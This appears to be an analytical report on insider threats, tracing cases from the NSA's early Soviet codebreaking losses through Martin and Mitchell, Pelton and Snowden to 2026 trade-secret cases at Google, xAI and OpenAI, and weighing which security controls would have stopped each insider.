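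Intelligence officers have reason to exaggerate what their agents achieve, especially when reporting to their superiors. Weisband was also the obvious source for their claim that American codebreaking had declined, so they may have judged his success by his own reports. But the document was internal, and the officers gained nothing by giving their own side the wrong cause for the decline.

In July 1948 Weisband asked Moscow to slow the changes because he feared exposure, and this request is harder to dismiss as evidence of his role. The losses had only just begun, and the order about landlines was still a month away. He evidently believed that Moscow was acting on his information and expected his colleagues to conclude the same. He could have been wrong about Moscow's reasons, since an agent sees only the results. But his handlers could have told him the changes had nothing to do with him,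 and as far as the published extracts show, they did not.

In April 1950 Carter Clarke, the U.S. Army's codebreaking chief, and Admiral Joseph Wenger told the FBI that they had feared a leak because the Soviets changed their domestic systems every time Arlington Hall broke into one. Without a leak, Soviet security staff would not have known when Arlington Hall had broken into a system.

### Other explanations

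The Army's inquiry and the Navy study both attributed the changes to ordinary Soviet security work. According to the NSA article on 1948, NSA's predecessor agencies held this view at first, and opinion moved strongly towards espionage only later.

Moscow replaced ciphers without any help from Weisband. Soviet foreign intelligence abandoned a codebook at the end of 1943, before he came to work at Arlington Hall. Gouzenko's defection, which Philby reported almost at once, gave Moscow another reason to overhaul its systems. Security reform would also explain the move to landlines, which protected every message, not just those in ciphers the Americans had broken.

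Clarke's pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cipher with careless flaws is easier for foreigners to break and more likely to attract a Soviet inspector's attention. We would therefore expect Moscow to replace the systems the Americans could read whether Weisband had exposed them or inspectors had found the flaws. Only the timing could distinguish the two explanations, and that would require the date of each American success and each Soviet change. NSA has not released most of those details.

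Some warnings may have come from other people. Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had run Soviet agents, told the FBI in November 1945 that Soviet intelligence had learned something about Arlington Hall's Russian work. Benson and Schindler also think that a second, unidentified Army codebreaking officer worked for Moscow until 1945. They call Weisband the only known Soviet agent inside American codebreaking from 1945 to 1950, but there may have been others, and information could also have leaked from the large British agency with which the Americans shared their results throughout.

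The dates rule out Philby, the other suspect people mention most often, as the main cause. He took up his Washington post in October 1949, a year or more after the Soviet systems had started to become unreadable. He could have compromised Venona and perhaps contributed to later changes. Benson attributes his access to reports he received in Washington and to his predecessor's files.

Cecil Phillips, who had worked beside Weisband, reviewed each of the lost systems for Benson's history. He found that Weisband had enough access to ruin nearly everything Arlington Hall had achieved against the Soviet Union since 1945, and had little doubt that Weisband played a part. But he wrote that none of the changes could be "absolutely attributed" to Weisband. In one case, Phillips doubted that Weisband or any other source had much direct effect on the cipher. In another, nobody could tell whether Moscow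 had issued new pads or a clerk had opened the next batch.

The most likely explanation is that Moscow already had reasons to improve its ciphers, and Weisband told it which ones needed urgent attention. That would account for both the memorandum and the Navy's finding that the changes looked like ordinary reform. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes that he "probably" alerted the Soviets. No one knows how long the Americans would have kept access to the traffic without him. If a general reform was already under way, he may have shortened their access by a few months on some systems and by years on others.

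### Korea, June 1950

North Korea's invasion of the South on 25 June 1950 took Washington by surprise. When NSA released its first history of codebreaking in the war, Nextgov's *NSA posts declassified intelligence from Korean War* (2000) attributed the failure to foresee the invasion to the Weisband affair. Gonzalez takes the argument furthest. North Korea got most of its arms and equipment from the Soviet Union, and she argues that American analysts who could still read Soviet messages would probably have noticed the shipments, which might have given policymakers time to avoid the war.

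Hatch and Benson, whose history Nextgov was reporting, do not go that far. They call the loss of 1948 perhaps the most significant in American intelligence history and say it deprived policymakers of vital information right up to the war. But they also describe an organisation that was paying very little attention to Korea.

Washington had placed South Korea outside the perimeter it intended to defend in the Pacific. The board that set priorities for American signals intelligence kept one list of subjects of greatest concern and a second list of subjects of high importance. In the month before the invasion, Japan and Korea together ranked fifteenth on the second list. The few listening stations in the region concentrated on China and other higher-ranked targets.

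In 1949, American operators picked up some North Korean messages because the senders used Soviet procedures. Analysts dropped the traffic after deciding it was not Soviet. Deliberate collection began only in April 1950, with two intercept positions. By the time of the invasion, operators had gathered about 200 messages, but nobody had processed any.

The staff was also tiny. Hatch and Benson count two half-time cryptanalysts and one linguist working on North Korea in June 1950. Frahm (2000), in *SIGINT and the Pusan Perimeter*, another NSA history, says that one of the part-timers was a specialist in message patterns, not a cryptanalyst, and that the linguist had been teaching himself Korean since the previous July. The Army's codebreaking service could call on two other Korean linguists, but they were at a language school in California and had no security clearances. No available dictionary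 listed North Korean military terms.

A shortage of money explains some of this. In April 1949 the board asked for $22 million and 1,410 more civilian employees. The secretary of defense sent the request back for further study and later rejected another for about half as much. Two months after the invasion, the Defense Department authorised 1,253 additional posts. By November 1950, 36 people were working on North Korea.

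Better staffing might not have produced a warning. In 1952 analysts reviewed the messages left unprocessed in June 1950 and found none that would have warned of the attack. The earliest message they could connect with the war dated from 27 June, two days after it began. This is good evidence that neglect of North Korean traffic did not cause the surprise, but it does not settle Gonzalez's argument, which concerns Soviet messages. The analysts could not search traffic that they could not decipher or that had gone by landline.

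Two clues came from Soviet communications that the Americans could still follow. From February 1950 the Soviet Union shipped large quantities of bandages and medicines to North Korea and Manchuria. Between February and mid-May, a Soviet listening network near Vladivostok also monitored South Korean communications much more closely than before. Hatch and Benson think these signs made sense only after the invasion. If the Americans had been able to read Soviet military messages, they might also have seen shipments of tanks and ammunition, which would have been harder to overlook. But those shipments might have looked like routine aid to an ally, since Washington already knew that Moscow was arming the North.

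Even a clear warning might not have changed the outcome, as the Chinese intervention later that year suggests. From July 1950, American analysts reading ordinary Chinese civil telegrams reported that troops were moving towards the Korean border. In November they found an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which Army intelligence officers estimated would supply thirty divisions. It is unclear how Washington's leaders reacted to the intercepts, but they had plenty of warning from other sources and decided that China was bluffing or had waited too long to intervene. China attacked in late November with thirty divisions.

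## Later insiders at the National Security Agency: Martin and Mitchell, Pelton, Snowden

President Truman set up the National Security Agency in 1952. By 1957 it had protections that Arlington Hall had lacked or had waived for Weisband. Every recruit had a polygraph (lie-detector) interview, and one of the armed services investigated the recruit's background. William Martin, Bernon Mitchell, Ronald Pelton and Edward Snowden all passed screening of this kind. As far as anyone has shown, all four decided to disclose secrets only after they had joined.

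### Two mathematicians, 1957 to 1960

Martin and Mitchell met in the early 1950s in Japan, where both worked in codebreaking for the US Navy. NSA recruited them separately from university, and they started on the same day, 8 July 1957. One of the agency's historians traced their screening in a secret 1963 study, which the agency later gave to a researcher (NSA, 2015). Mitchell had an interim clearance after two weeks and Martin after five. To get one, a recruit needed only a clean search of government files and a satisfactory polygraph interview. The full background investigation came afterwards, and Martin worked in the research office for more than three months before his final clearance arrived in May 1958.

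Defense Department rules allowed interim clearances only in emergencies. NSA had invoked the emergency clause in 1951, during the Korean War, and was still using it for all new employees in 1960.

Mitchell told the polygraph examiner about sexual experiments in his youth, and an evaluator decided that these did not disqualify him. NSA promised confidentiality to people who took the test and did not pass the admission on, so the Air Force investigators who looked into his background lacked that lead. In some cases a single mid-grade evaluator judged both the polygraph results and the background report, and nobody reviewed the decision. In the files, one person described Mitchell as retiring and at times anti-social, and another called Martin "an insufferable egotist". It is hard to see how an evaluator could have predicted a defection from these remarks, since plenty of good mathematicians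 must have had similar references.

Better clues appeared after the two men had joined. In February 1959 they complained to Wayne Hays, an Ohio congressman, about American spy flights over other countries, and he did nothing. That autumn NSA sent Martin to the University of Illinois on a fellowship, where he mixed with people whom investigators later described as communists. In December he and Mitchell broke NSA rules by travelling to Cuba and Mexico without telling the agency. They mentioned the trip to relatives and acquaintances when they got back, but nobody told their supervisors or the security office.

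Accounts of that trip conflict. The NSA historian writing in 1963 was not sure it had taken place. A 1978 memorandum, drawing on what the men had since told visitors to the Soviet Union, described it as a first attempt to defect, which Soviet officials rejected. In NSA's *Betrayers of the Trust*, David Mowry, another agency historian, writes that the two offered their services to a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City, agreed to spy from inside NSA, and asked to be taken out within a few months. If so, NSA employed two Soviet agents for about half a year. The original investigators interviewed about 450 people who had known one man or the other and found no sign of earlier spying.

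Martin and Mitchell left for good on 25 June 1960, the day after their annual leave began, and reached Havana by way of Mexico City on 1 July. NSA expected them back on 15 July. Their supervisor reported them absent on the 18th but did not try to reach them until the 25th, and the security office heard a day later. A week after that, police opened Mitchell's safe deposit box and found a statement explaining why he and Martin wanted Soviet citizenship. He had left the key in his apartment, where someone was sure to find it. NSA later required supervisors to report an unexplained absence within hours (two, by Mowry's account). That rule would have helped NSA start its damage assessment sooner, but it would not have stopped the defection, because both men were in Cuba two weeks before they were due back.

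At their Moscow press conference on 6 September, Martin and Mitchell said the United States was reading the secure communications of more than forty countries. In private, Mitchell later told Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who was lecturing in Leningrad, that Soviet officers had questioned him intensively for about a year. He said he had helped them make their codes harder for the Americans to break. Martin told another visitor that he had discussed "foreign codes" but no American ones.

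Mowry believes Martin and Mitchell did very little damage. He argues that Moscow already knew most of what they could reveal about operations against it, and that the allies probably did not react because governments cannot usually replace their ciphers quickly. The first argument may be right. The second is weaker, since the Soviet Union changed several of its own systems within months in 1948. In the 1970s, NSA's head of operations concluded only that there was not enough conclusive evidence of damage to support a prosecution, which is a much narrower finding than Mowry's.

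Since Martin and Mitchell apparently took no papers, document controls would have caught nothing. Restricting information to those who needed it would have helped most. The two were junior mathematicians in a research office, and it is hard to think of a task that required them to know whose messages the agency could read. Someone told them anyway, or took little trouble to keep it from them.

### What the congressional inquiry changed

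The House Committee on Un-American Activities published its report on 13 August 1962. It criticised the routine use of interim clearances and the practice of leaving a decision to one evaluator. It also thought NSA should have used polygraph results as leads for investigators rather than as verdicts. The agency had already fixed much of this. It ended interim clearances in October 1960, the same month that Joseph Carroll, an Air Force general whom the defense secretary had sent to inspect NSA, objected to them. An agency memorandum, NSA's *Personnel Security Background Investigations*, set out the rule that no recruit could do fully productive work before a final clearance. Mowry credits the House inquiry with the reforms, but the most important one came nearly two years before the committee reported.

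The agency also began having at least two people in the security office and two in the personnel office judge each applicant independently, which amounted to two-person authorisation for hiring. Investigators received the leads from polygraph interviews, and applicants went through psychological screening. Congress mainly supplied legal authority. The House passed a bill in 1962 that would have required a full investigation before employment and let the defense secretary dismiss NSA staff without the usual procedures. The Senate did not act on it that year, and Congress enacted a version in 1964.

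Part of the response was misdirected. NSA reviewed more than a thousand security files and dismissed 26 employees for what it called sexual deviations. The committee took the dismissals as proof that the agency had been hiring security risks. But NSA's own findings did not link the defection to sexuality. Its investigators had found no evidence for the rumour that Martin and Mitchell were gay, and they attributed the defection to arrogance and resentment, with no clear motive.

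Stricter hiring also did nothing about people already inside, such as Jack Dunlap, an Army sergeant at NSA who betrayed the agency in the same period.

### Ronald Pelton's memory

Pelton had learned Russian in the Air Force and worked at NSA from November 1965 to July 1979, where his final salary was $24,500. In April 1979 he filed for bankruptcy. Schmidt (1985) reported in *FBI Says Spy Suspect Admits Selling Data* that he listed debts of $64,650 against assets that included $6.80 in cash, four old cars and a bowling ball. He resigned three months later.

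On 14 January 1980 Pelton telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and arranged to visit. The FBI was tapping the line. In *U.S. v. Pelton*, Judge Herbert Murray (1986) listed recordings of two calls among the evidence prosecutors planned to use. Agents watching the building therefore expected a visitor, but they did not see him well enough to identify him. According to ClearanceJobs (2014), a site for people with security clearances, KGB officers had him shave off his beard, then sent him out the back door with the embassy's workers and onto the bus that took them home.

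During that first visit Pelton gave away Operation Ivy Bells in conversation. Since the 1970s the Navy and NSA had been tapping a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Pacific coast. His disclosure ended the tap, which had served as a detection method.

The KGB then debriefed Pelton in Vienna, in October 1980 and January 1983. Each time he stayed in the Soviet ambassador's apartment for three or four days and spent about eight hours a day writing answers to written questions from a KGB officer, Anatoly Slavnov. The questions covered nearly everything he had worked on, including his own 1978 paper on Soviet signals, which prosecutors later called an encyclopedia of the agency's successes and failures. The prosecution accused him of revealing five projects, though he told the FBI that the Soviets had shown little interest in three of them.

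Moscow paid Pelton about $35,000 in all, including $15,000 on the 1983 trip. His knowledge kept some value for years. In April 1985, almost six years after leaving NSA, he returned to Vienna but failed to meet his contact. In July a caller asked him to try again in October.

By then the FBI was investigating Pelton because of information from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had asked the Americans for asylum in August 1985. Yurchenko had met a former NSA employee at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980 and remembered his red hair, but did not know his name. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Capital Hit by Fourth Spy Arrest in Five Days* (1985) quotes sources who called Yurchenko's information "very sparse". FBI agents searched NSA's personnel files for red-haired analysts and matched Pelton's voice to the 1980 recordings. They followed him from October and bugged his car and home,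 but heard nothing incriminating.

On 24 November two agents questioned Pelton in an Annapolis hotel and played him the tape. He eventually admitted selling secrets. One of the agents, David Faulkner, testified that Pelton called it the biggest mistake of his life and blamed his money troubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questioning of Spy Suspect Recalled* (1986). Pelton's statements to the agents were most of the evidence against him, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *FBI methods are questioned in Pelton trial*. Yurchenko, the only other person who could have described the embassy meeting, had gone back to Moscow three weeks before the questioning.

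A jury convicted Pelton in June 1986, and he received three life terms plus ten years. The government had avoided such a trial in Weisband's case, but for Pelton's it declassified limited material and planned to have a senior NSA official explain signals intelligence to the jury. Moscow already knew about the cable tap, so the government had less to lose by discussing it.

Pelton had passed vetting and held clearances for particular compartments, which were the controls NSA relied on. But writing a survey of everything the agency knew about Soviet signals required access to all the material that went into it. NSA could have divided the survey among several writers, but that would have made it somewhat less useful, and one person would still have had to read the whole. Clearances also failed to stop James Hall, an Army signals analyst who sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union from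 1983 to 1988.

Limits on copying files would not have stopped Pelton, because he copied none. Logging and physical zones would not have stopped him either, because he was in Vienna when he wrote down what he remembered.

Departure checks offered the best chance of limiting the harm. Pelton's bankruptcy filing was a public record, made while he still held his clearances. A security officer who had read it could have talked to him about his debts before he resigned, or at least recorded that he had left with unusual knowledge and no money. Six months after he left, the FBI had his voice on tape. His old colleagues might have recognised it at once if the FBI had known which agency to ask. Identifying him that winter would have been too late to protect the cable tap, but it might have prevented the sessions in Vienna.

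### Edward Snowden's access

Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he had worked as a system administrator. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). He gave a selection to journalists, who began to publish in June 2013 and used only a small part. Unlike the others, he went to the press and not to a foreign intelligence service. He also exposed at least one programme that a federal appeals court later ruled unlawful, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. He still fits this report's definition of an insider, and the controls would have had to work the same way whatever his reasons.

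The administrators who maintain and configure computer systems must be able to reach a file to back it up, move it to a new server or repair its settings, even if they have no need to know what it contains. A compartment is a list of the people who may read something, but a network enforces that list through settings on a machine that an administrator controls. NSA calls this kind of control privileged access.

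The agency also had data transfer agents, employees allowed to use removable media, such as portable drives, to move data on or off a system. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who says Snowden had both kinds of access. The first let him reach the documents, and the second let him take them out of the building.

Snowden took far more material than the earlier insiders. Spread over the whole ten months, 1.5 million documents is about 5,000 a day, far more than he could have read or remembered. Copying limits and logging with review, which were useless against Pelton, therefore had a good chance of exposing Snowden early. They could still have missed him, because administrators sometimes move files in bulk. Two-person authorisation for each use of removable media would also have made it harder for him to act alone.

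NSA had vetted Snowden, divided its secrets into compartments, guarded its buildings and restricted removable media. The compartments failed because they did not apply to the people who ran the computers. The media restrictions failed partly because the agency did not know how many people were exempt.

### Forty reforms

In June 2013 NSA began a campaign called Secure the Net, which came to include 40 measures. The director, General Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators, and that August he said the agency would cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent. He wanted all the measures finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40.

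Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check. From January to July 2016, auditors examined the seven of the 40 measures that they thought mattered most for controlling people with privileged access. They visited NSA's headquarters and sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The report was secret until June 2017, when the Pentagon released a redacted version after a freedom of information request, as Government Executive (2017) reported.

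| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| A new model for administering systems, with tiers of access | Done |
| A count of system administrators | Done |
| Two people required to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| A second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly done |
| Software to monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done, and the number kept rising |
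| Fewer data transfer agents | Not done, and the number kept rising |

The two-person rule for machine rooms left a gap. Two people had to open the door, but at three of the four sites, auditors found unlocked server racks inside, so either person could get to the equipment once they were in. NSA had no guidance on who should hold the keys.

After the leaks, NSA set out to reduce staff access, but it did not know how many privileged users it had started with. It had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet, which it could not produce for the auditors, and its list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. The agency therefore revoked the access of a large group of users and made them reapply with a reason, and in early 2014 it did the same with all the data transfer agents. This was a sensible way to get a reliable count for the first time, but NSA then treated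 the new count as the reduction. Because it had fewer data transfer agents than it had previously guessed, it declared that measure complete, and the number of agents rose steadily over the following year.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) said that NSA had "culled" its administrators, and the agency did remove access from people who did not need it. But the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the number of people with some form of privileged access increased consistently once they could reapply. The public version of its report redacts the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was.

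The gap in monitoring was probably the most serious, given what Snowden had done. An authorized administrator logging in as himself can pass tiered access controls and two-factor authentication, but someone reviewing a log of his copying might notice him. Three years after the leaks, NSA did not have software monitoring everyone with privileged access.

NSA told the auditors that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that finishing by June 2015 had not been feasible. It called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted the last point but objected that the agency had no overall plan and no way to tell when a measure was complete. Officials admitted that they had sometimes written up a measure after reporting it as finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. NSA agreed with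 all the recommendations, but its plan for the second proof of identity still left out some administrators.

The auditors chose the seven measures for their importance, so the results are weak evidence about the other 33, some of which may have worked well. They also checked whether NSA had put the controls in place, not how much those controls would have hindered a second Snowden.

Still, this was the second time reviewers had gone back after a scandal and found much of the work undone. The 1952 security review had reached a similar conclusion about the changes recommended in 1948. The reforms after Martin and Mitchell went better, probably more because of the kind of change involved than because of greater determination. In 1960 NSA could stop issuing interim clearances, even though slower hiring made recruitment harder. In 2013 it had to restrict the access of people who kept the network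 running, and it didn't know at the start how many of them there were.

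## Linwei Ding and the copying of Google's AI files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential documents about the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its AI models. He did not have the special access that Snowden had, but his job entitled him to read material of that kind. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge has since thrown out the espionage counts, and both sides are appealing. Because the case went to trial, the public knows more about it than about any other theft by an insider at an AI developer.

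### What Ding could see and what he took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this work gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it. He began uploading documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023.

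Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Several covered the specifications of tensor processing units (TPUs), which are AI chips that Google designs, along with the machines that hold them and the software that lets them communicate. The rest concerned GPU systems, a custom network card and the program that assigns work to thousands of chips.

The files Ding copied did not include model weights. They would only have helped someone with money, chips and engineers build a better machine for training a model, mainly by saving time. Government experts testified that he could "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

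Published figures for the theft vary because investigators kept finding more files and people counted different things. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files, and the 2025 version mentioned more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported the government's total as of June 2026 as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The jury had to consider only 105 documents. These are probably the "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

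### The companies in China

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The pay was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent almost five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf, but he never told Google about the company.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still employed by Google. Zhisuan planned to sell software for managing clusters of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. A startup programme called MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake, and Ding presented the company at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. Five days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's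 computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, answered that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Copying the secrets was still enough for a theft conviction if Ding meant to profit from them and knew it would hurt Google.

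### Nineteen months

Google had data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs certain transfers out of a company's network but has to detect that the material is sensitive. Ding copied the contents of Google's files into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals. He sent them to an account on Google's own cloud service, which probably looked less odd than an outside server would have. He also took only a small number at a time, averaging fewer than four documents a day, compared with Snowden's 5,000.

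In a March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice described this as evading the loss-prevention system. In the indictments, prosecutors claimed only that it helped him evade "immediate detection". The indictments' wording is more accurate because Google's records contained the uploads. Investigators found them as soon as they searched his network history, but they didn't search it until the end of December 2023.

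Google had an earlier chance to discover the copying. On 2 December Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all material from his job. He did not mention the uploads of the previous year.

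Google seems to have accepted this. On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. In the two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. On about 29 December, Google learned of his talk at the Beijing conference. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and finally looked at what he had uploaded since 2022.

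| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first upload until Google found it | 21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| From the Beijing talk until Google heard of it | 24 November to 29 December 2023 | 5 weeks |
| From the new upload until the interview | 2 to 8 December 2023 | 6 days |
| From the interview until Google cut off his access | 8 to 29 December 2023 | 3 weeks |
| From the cut-off until the FBI searched his home | 29 December 2023 to 6 January 2024 | 8 days |

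The FBI seized his devices the day before his flight.

A search of Ding's history on 8 December would have revealed the whole theft to Google before he downloaded the documents. It might not have prevented the download, since he could reach his personal account from anywhere.

Google's security staff also had a tool that raised an alert if someone swiped an employee's badge at an office while that employee's account was in use somewhere else. On 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, another employee swiped his badge at his office in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that prosecutors said at trial this was his former intern. The swipes made Ding appear to be at the office to anyone who checked only the door records, but they should have set off the alert if he was logged in from China at the time.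 The 2024 indictment describes the tool and the swipes but mentions no alert in Ding's case. Google discovered the swipes from camera footage after it had already cut off his access.

### What the court decided

Under American law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and it is valuable because others don't have it. Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed all three tests. Google had published some of the technology in patents. Some documents carried no confidentiality notice, while others, including a picture of a cartoon, carried one for no good reason. Many were open to more than 160,000 Google employees. The lawyers also said that any one document had little value on its own, since Google's advantage came from the billions it had spent on its data centres.

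The jury rejected this after three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In late June Judge Vince Chhabria denied him an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

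Economic espionage requires that intent, which the timing of the evidence made hard to prove. The uploads had ended by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, including an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came from that autumn and later. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to the download of December 2023, but Chhabria told them they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft.

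On 20 August 2026 the judge threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reported a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported the fine as $25,000.

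The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus.

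The courts have so far found that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he did it for China. Nothing suggests that he was a penetration agent. His first known contact with Rongshu came three years after Google hired him.

### xAI and the Tensor processor

Two other cases, one alleged by a company and one by a prosecutor, involve different ways of taking files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. According to its complaint, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and in July copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage shortly before resigning. xAI says it discovered the copying in August, after he had left, and that he then admitted taking files. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to keep things as they were until a court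 could weigh the evidence, and it did not establish that he had stolen anything.

If the complaint is accurate, Li did the copying in days, while Ding took a year. A monthly log review would have been enough to catch Ding, but Li could have finished and left between two reviews.

The other case also involves Google, and concerns the security features of the Tensor processor in its Pixel phones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026), filed that February, charges Google hardware engineer Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with conspiring to steal trade secrets. It alleges that Samaneh sent more than 300 files to a foreign messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, in channels named after family members. Soroor, an intern for about three months in 2022, allegedly sent more than 35. Khosravi had applied to Google more than 40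 times without success and worked for another chip company.

In June 2022 Google's systems detected that Soroor had copied internal files to a portable drive, and she signed a statement that she had deleted everything and sent nothing outside Google. In July 2023 they detected uploads by her sister, Samaneh. Google interviewed Samaneh, withdrew her access and dismissed her that September, after she too signed a statement that she had shared nothing. Prosecutors say both statements were false.

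Ding's statement in December 2023 was therefore at least the third of its kind that Google had collected in eighteen months. A signed denial is useful in court because it shows that a person knew the rules and lied, but the company can't rely on it to learn where its files are. Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access after her interview, which was more than it did at first with Ding. By the prosecutors' dates, though, she had used an outside messaging service for almost two years while Google's systems were logging transfers to such services.

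### The seven controls against Ding

Logging with review came closest to stopping Ding. Google had the logs, and a reviewer who checked his uploads to personal accounts in the summer of 2022 could have ended the theft within weeks. Reading everybody's logs that closely would take a large staff and flag many innocent people. But after the interview of 8 December, Google needed to read only Ding's, which would have taken little effort. If Chhabria was right that the theft was feeble, it is worrying that it lasted so long, because a trained agent would presumably have been more careful.

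Google's limits on copying files out failed because they could not recognise rewritten material. Google could have stopped Ding's method by blocking personal storage accounts on any laptop that opened its most sensitive designs, though this would have annoyed engineers. The block would not have stopped someone from photographing a screen with a phone, which prosecutors say the defendants in the Tensor case also did. Only a room without phones prevents that. Google's badge-controlled floors did not stop Ding because he could read the documents on a laptop.

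Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how well Google had compartmented its secrets. According to the indictments, Google limited them to employees whose duties related to them. If the defence was right that 160,000 people could open many of the documents, those documents were effectively not compartmented. A jury can find that a company took legally reasonable steps to protect its secrets even if those steps would not have satisfied an NSA security officer. Ding worked on GPU software, yet two of the four original counts concerned TPU architecture. He may have needed some of that information, since the same data centres hold both kinds of chip, but stricter compartments would probably have reduced what he could take.

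Requiring a second person's approval for each document would have stopped ordinary engineering. Google could have required it for any transfer to an account outside the company, though a colleague might have approved the transfers, since one was willing to swipe Ding's badge for him. No one has shown that vetting in 2019 would have found anything. A later check on outside business interests might have turned up Zhisuan, which he was promoting to investors by name. Departure checks helped only at the end, when Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January, three days before his flight.

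Most of these measures could have worked against Ding because he needed the documents. The 14,000 pages of chip and software designs were valuable for their detail, which nobody could have memorized. The technology's existence was already public, since Google rents TPUs to customers and describes parts of them in patents. Google's data centres also kept working as before after the theft.

An insider can reveal that a secret programme exists, as Weisband could, without copying a file. Someone at an AI company could tell a hostile group which of the group's accounts the misuse monitors had found. Limits on copying would not catch that, and the logs would show an employee reading what they were supposed to read. The company's only defence would be to let few people know and to choose them well.

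## The recording device at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI security staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television and hidden it with toilet paper. Nine days later the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Ding took documents from Google, whereas a recorder in a meeting room captures conversation, the source of much of what Weisband knew.

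The case has not come to trial. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. Most of the details come from the criminal complaint and later court filings, and a jury may not accept them.

### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Before that he spent five years at Meta. Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that his online profiles described him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for AI agents.

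Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the conference room or attend its meetings. Executives used it to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed him near the room about six times in September, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera when the recorder was installed, so there is probably no footage of the installation. OpenAI says the recorder was installed around 28 September, two days before its staff found it.

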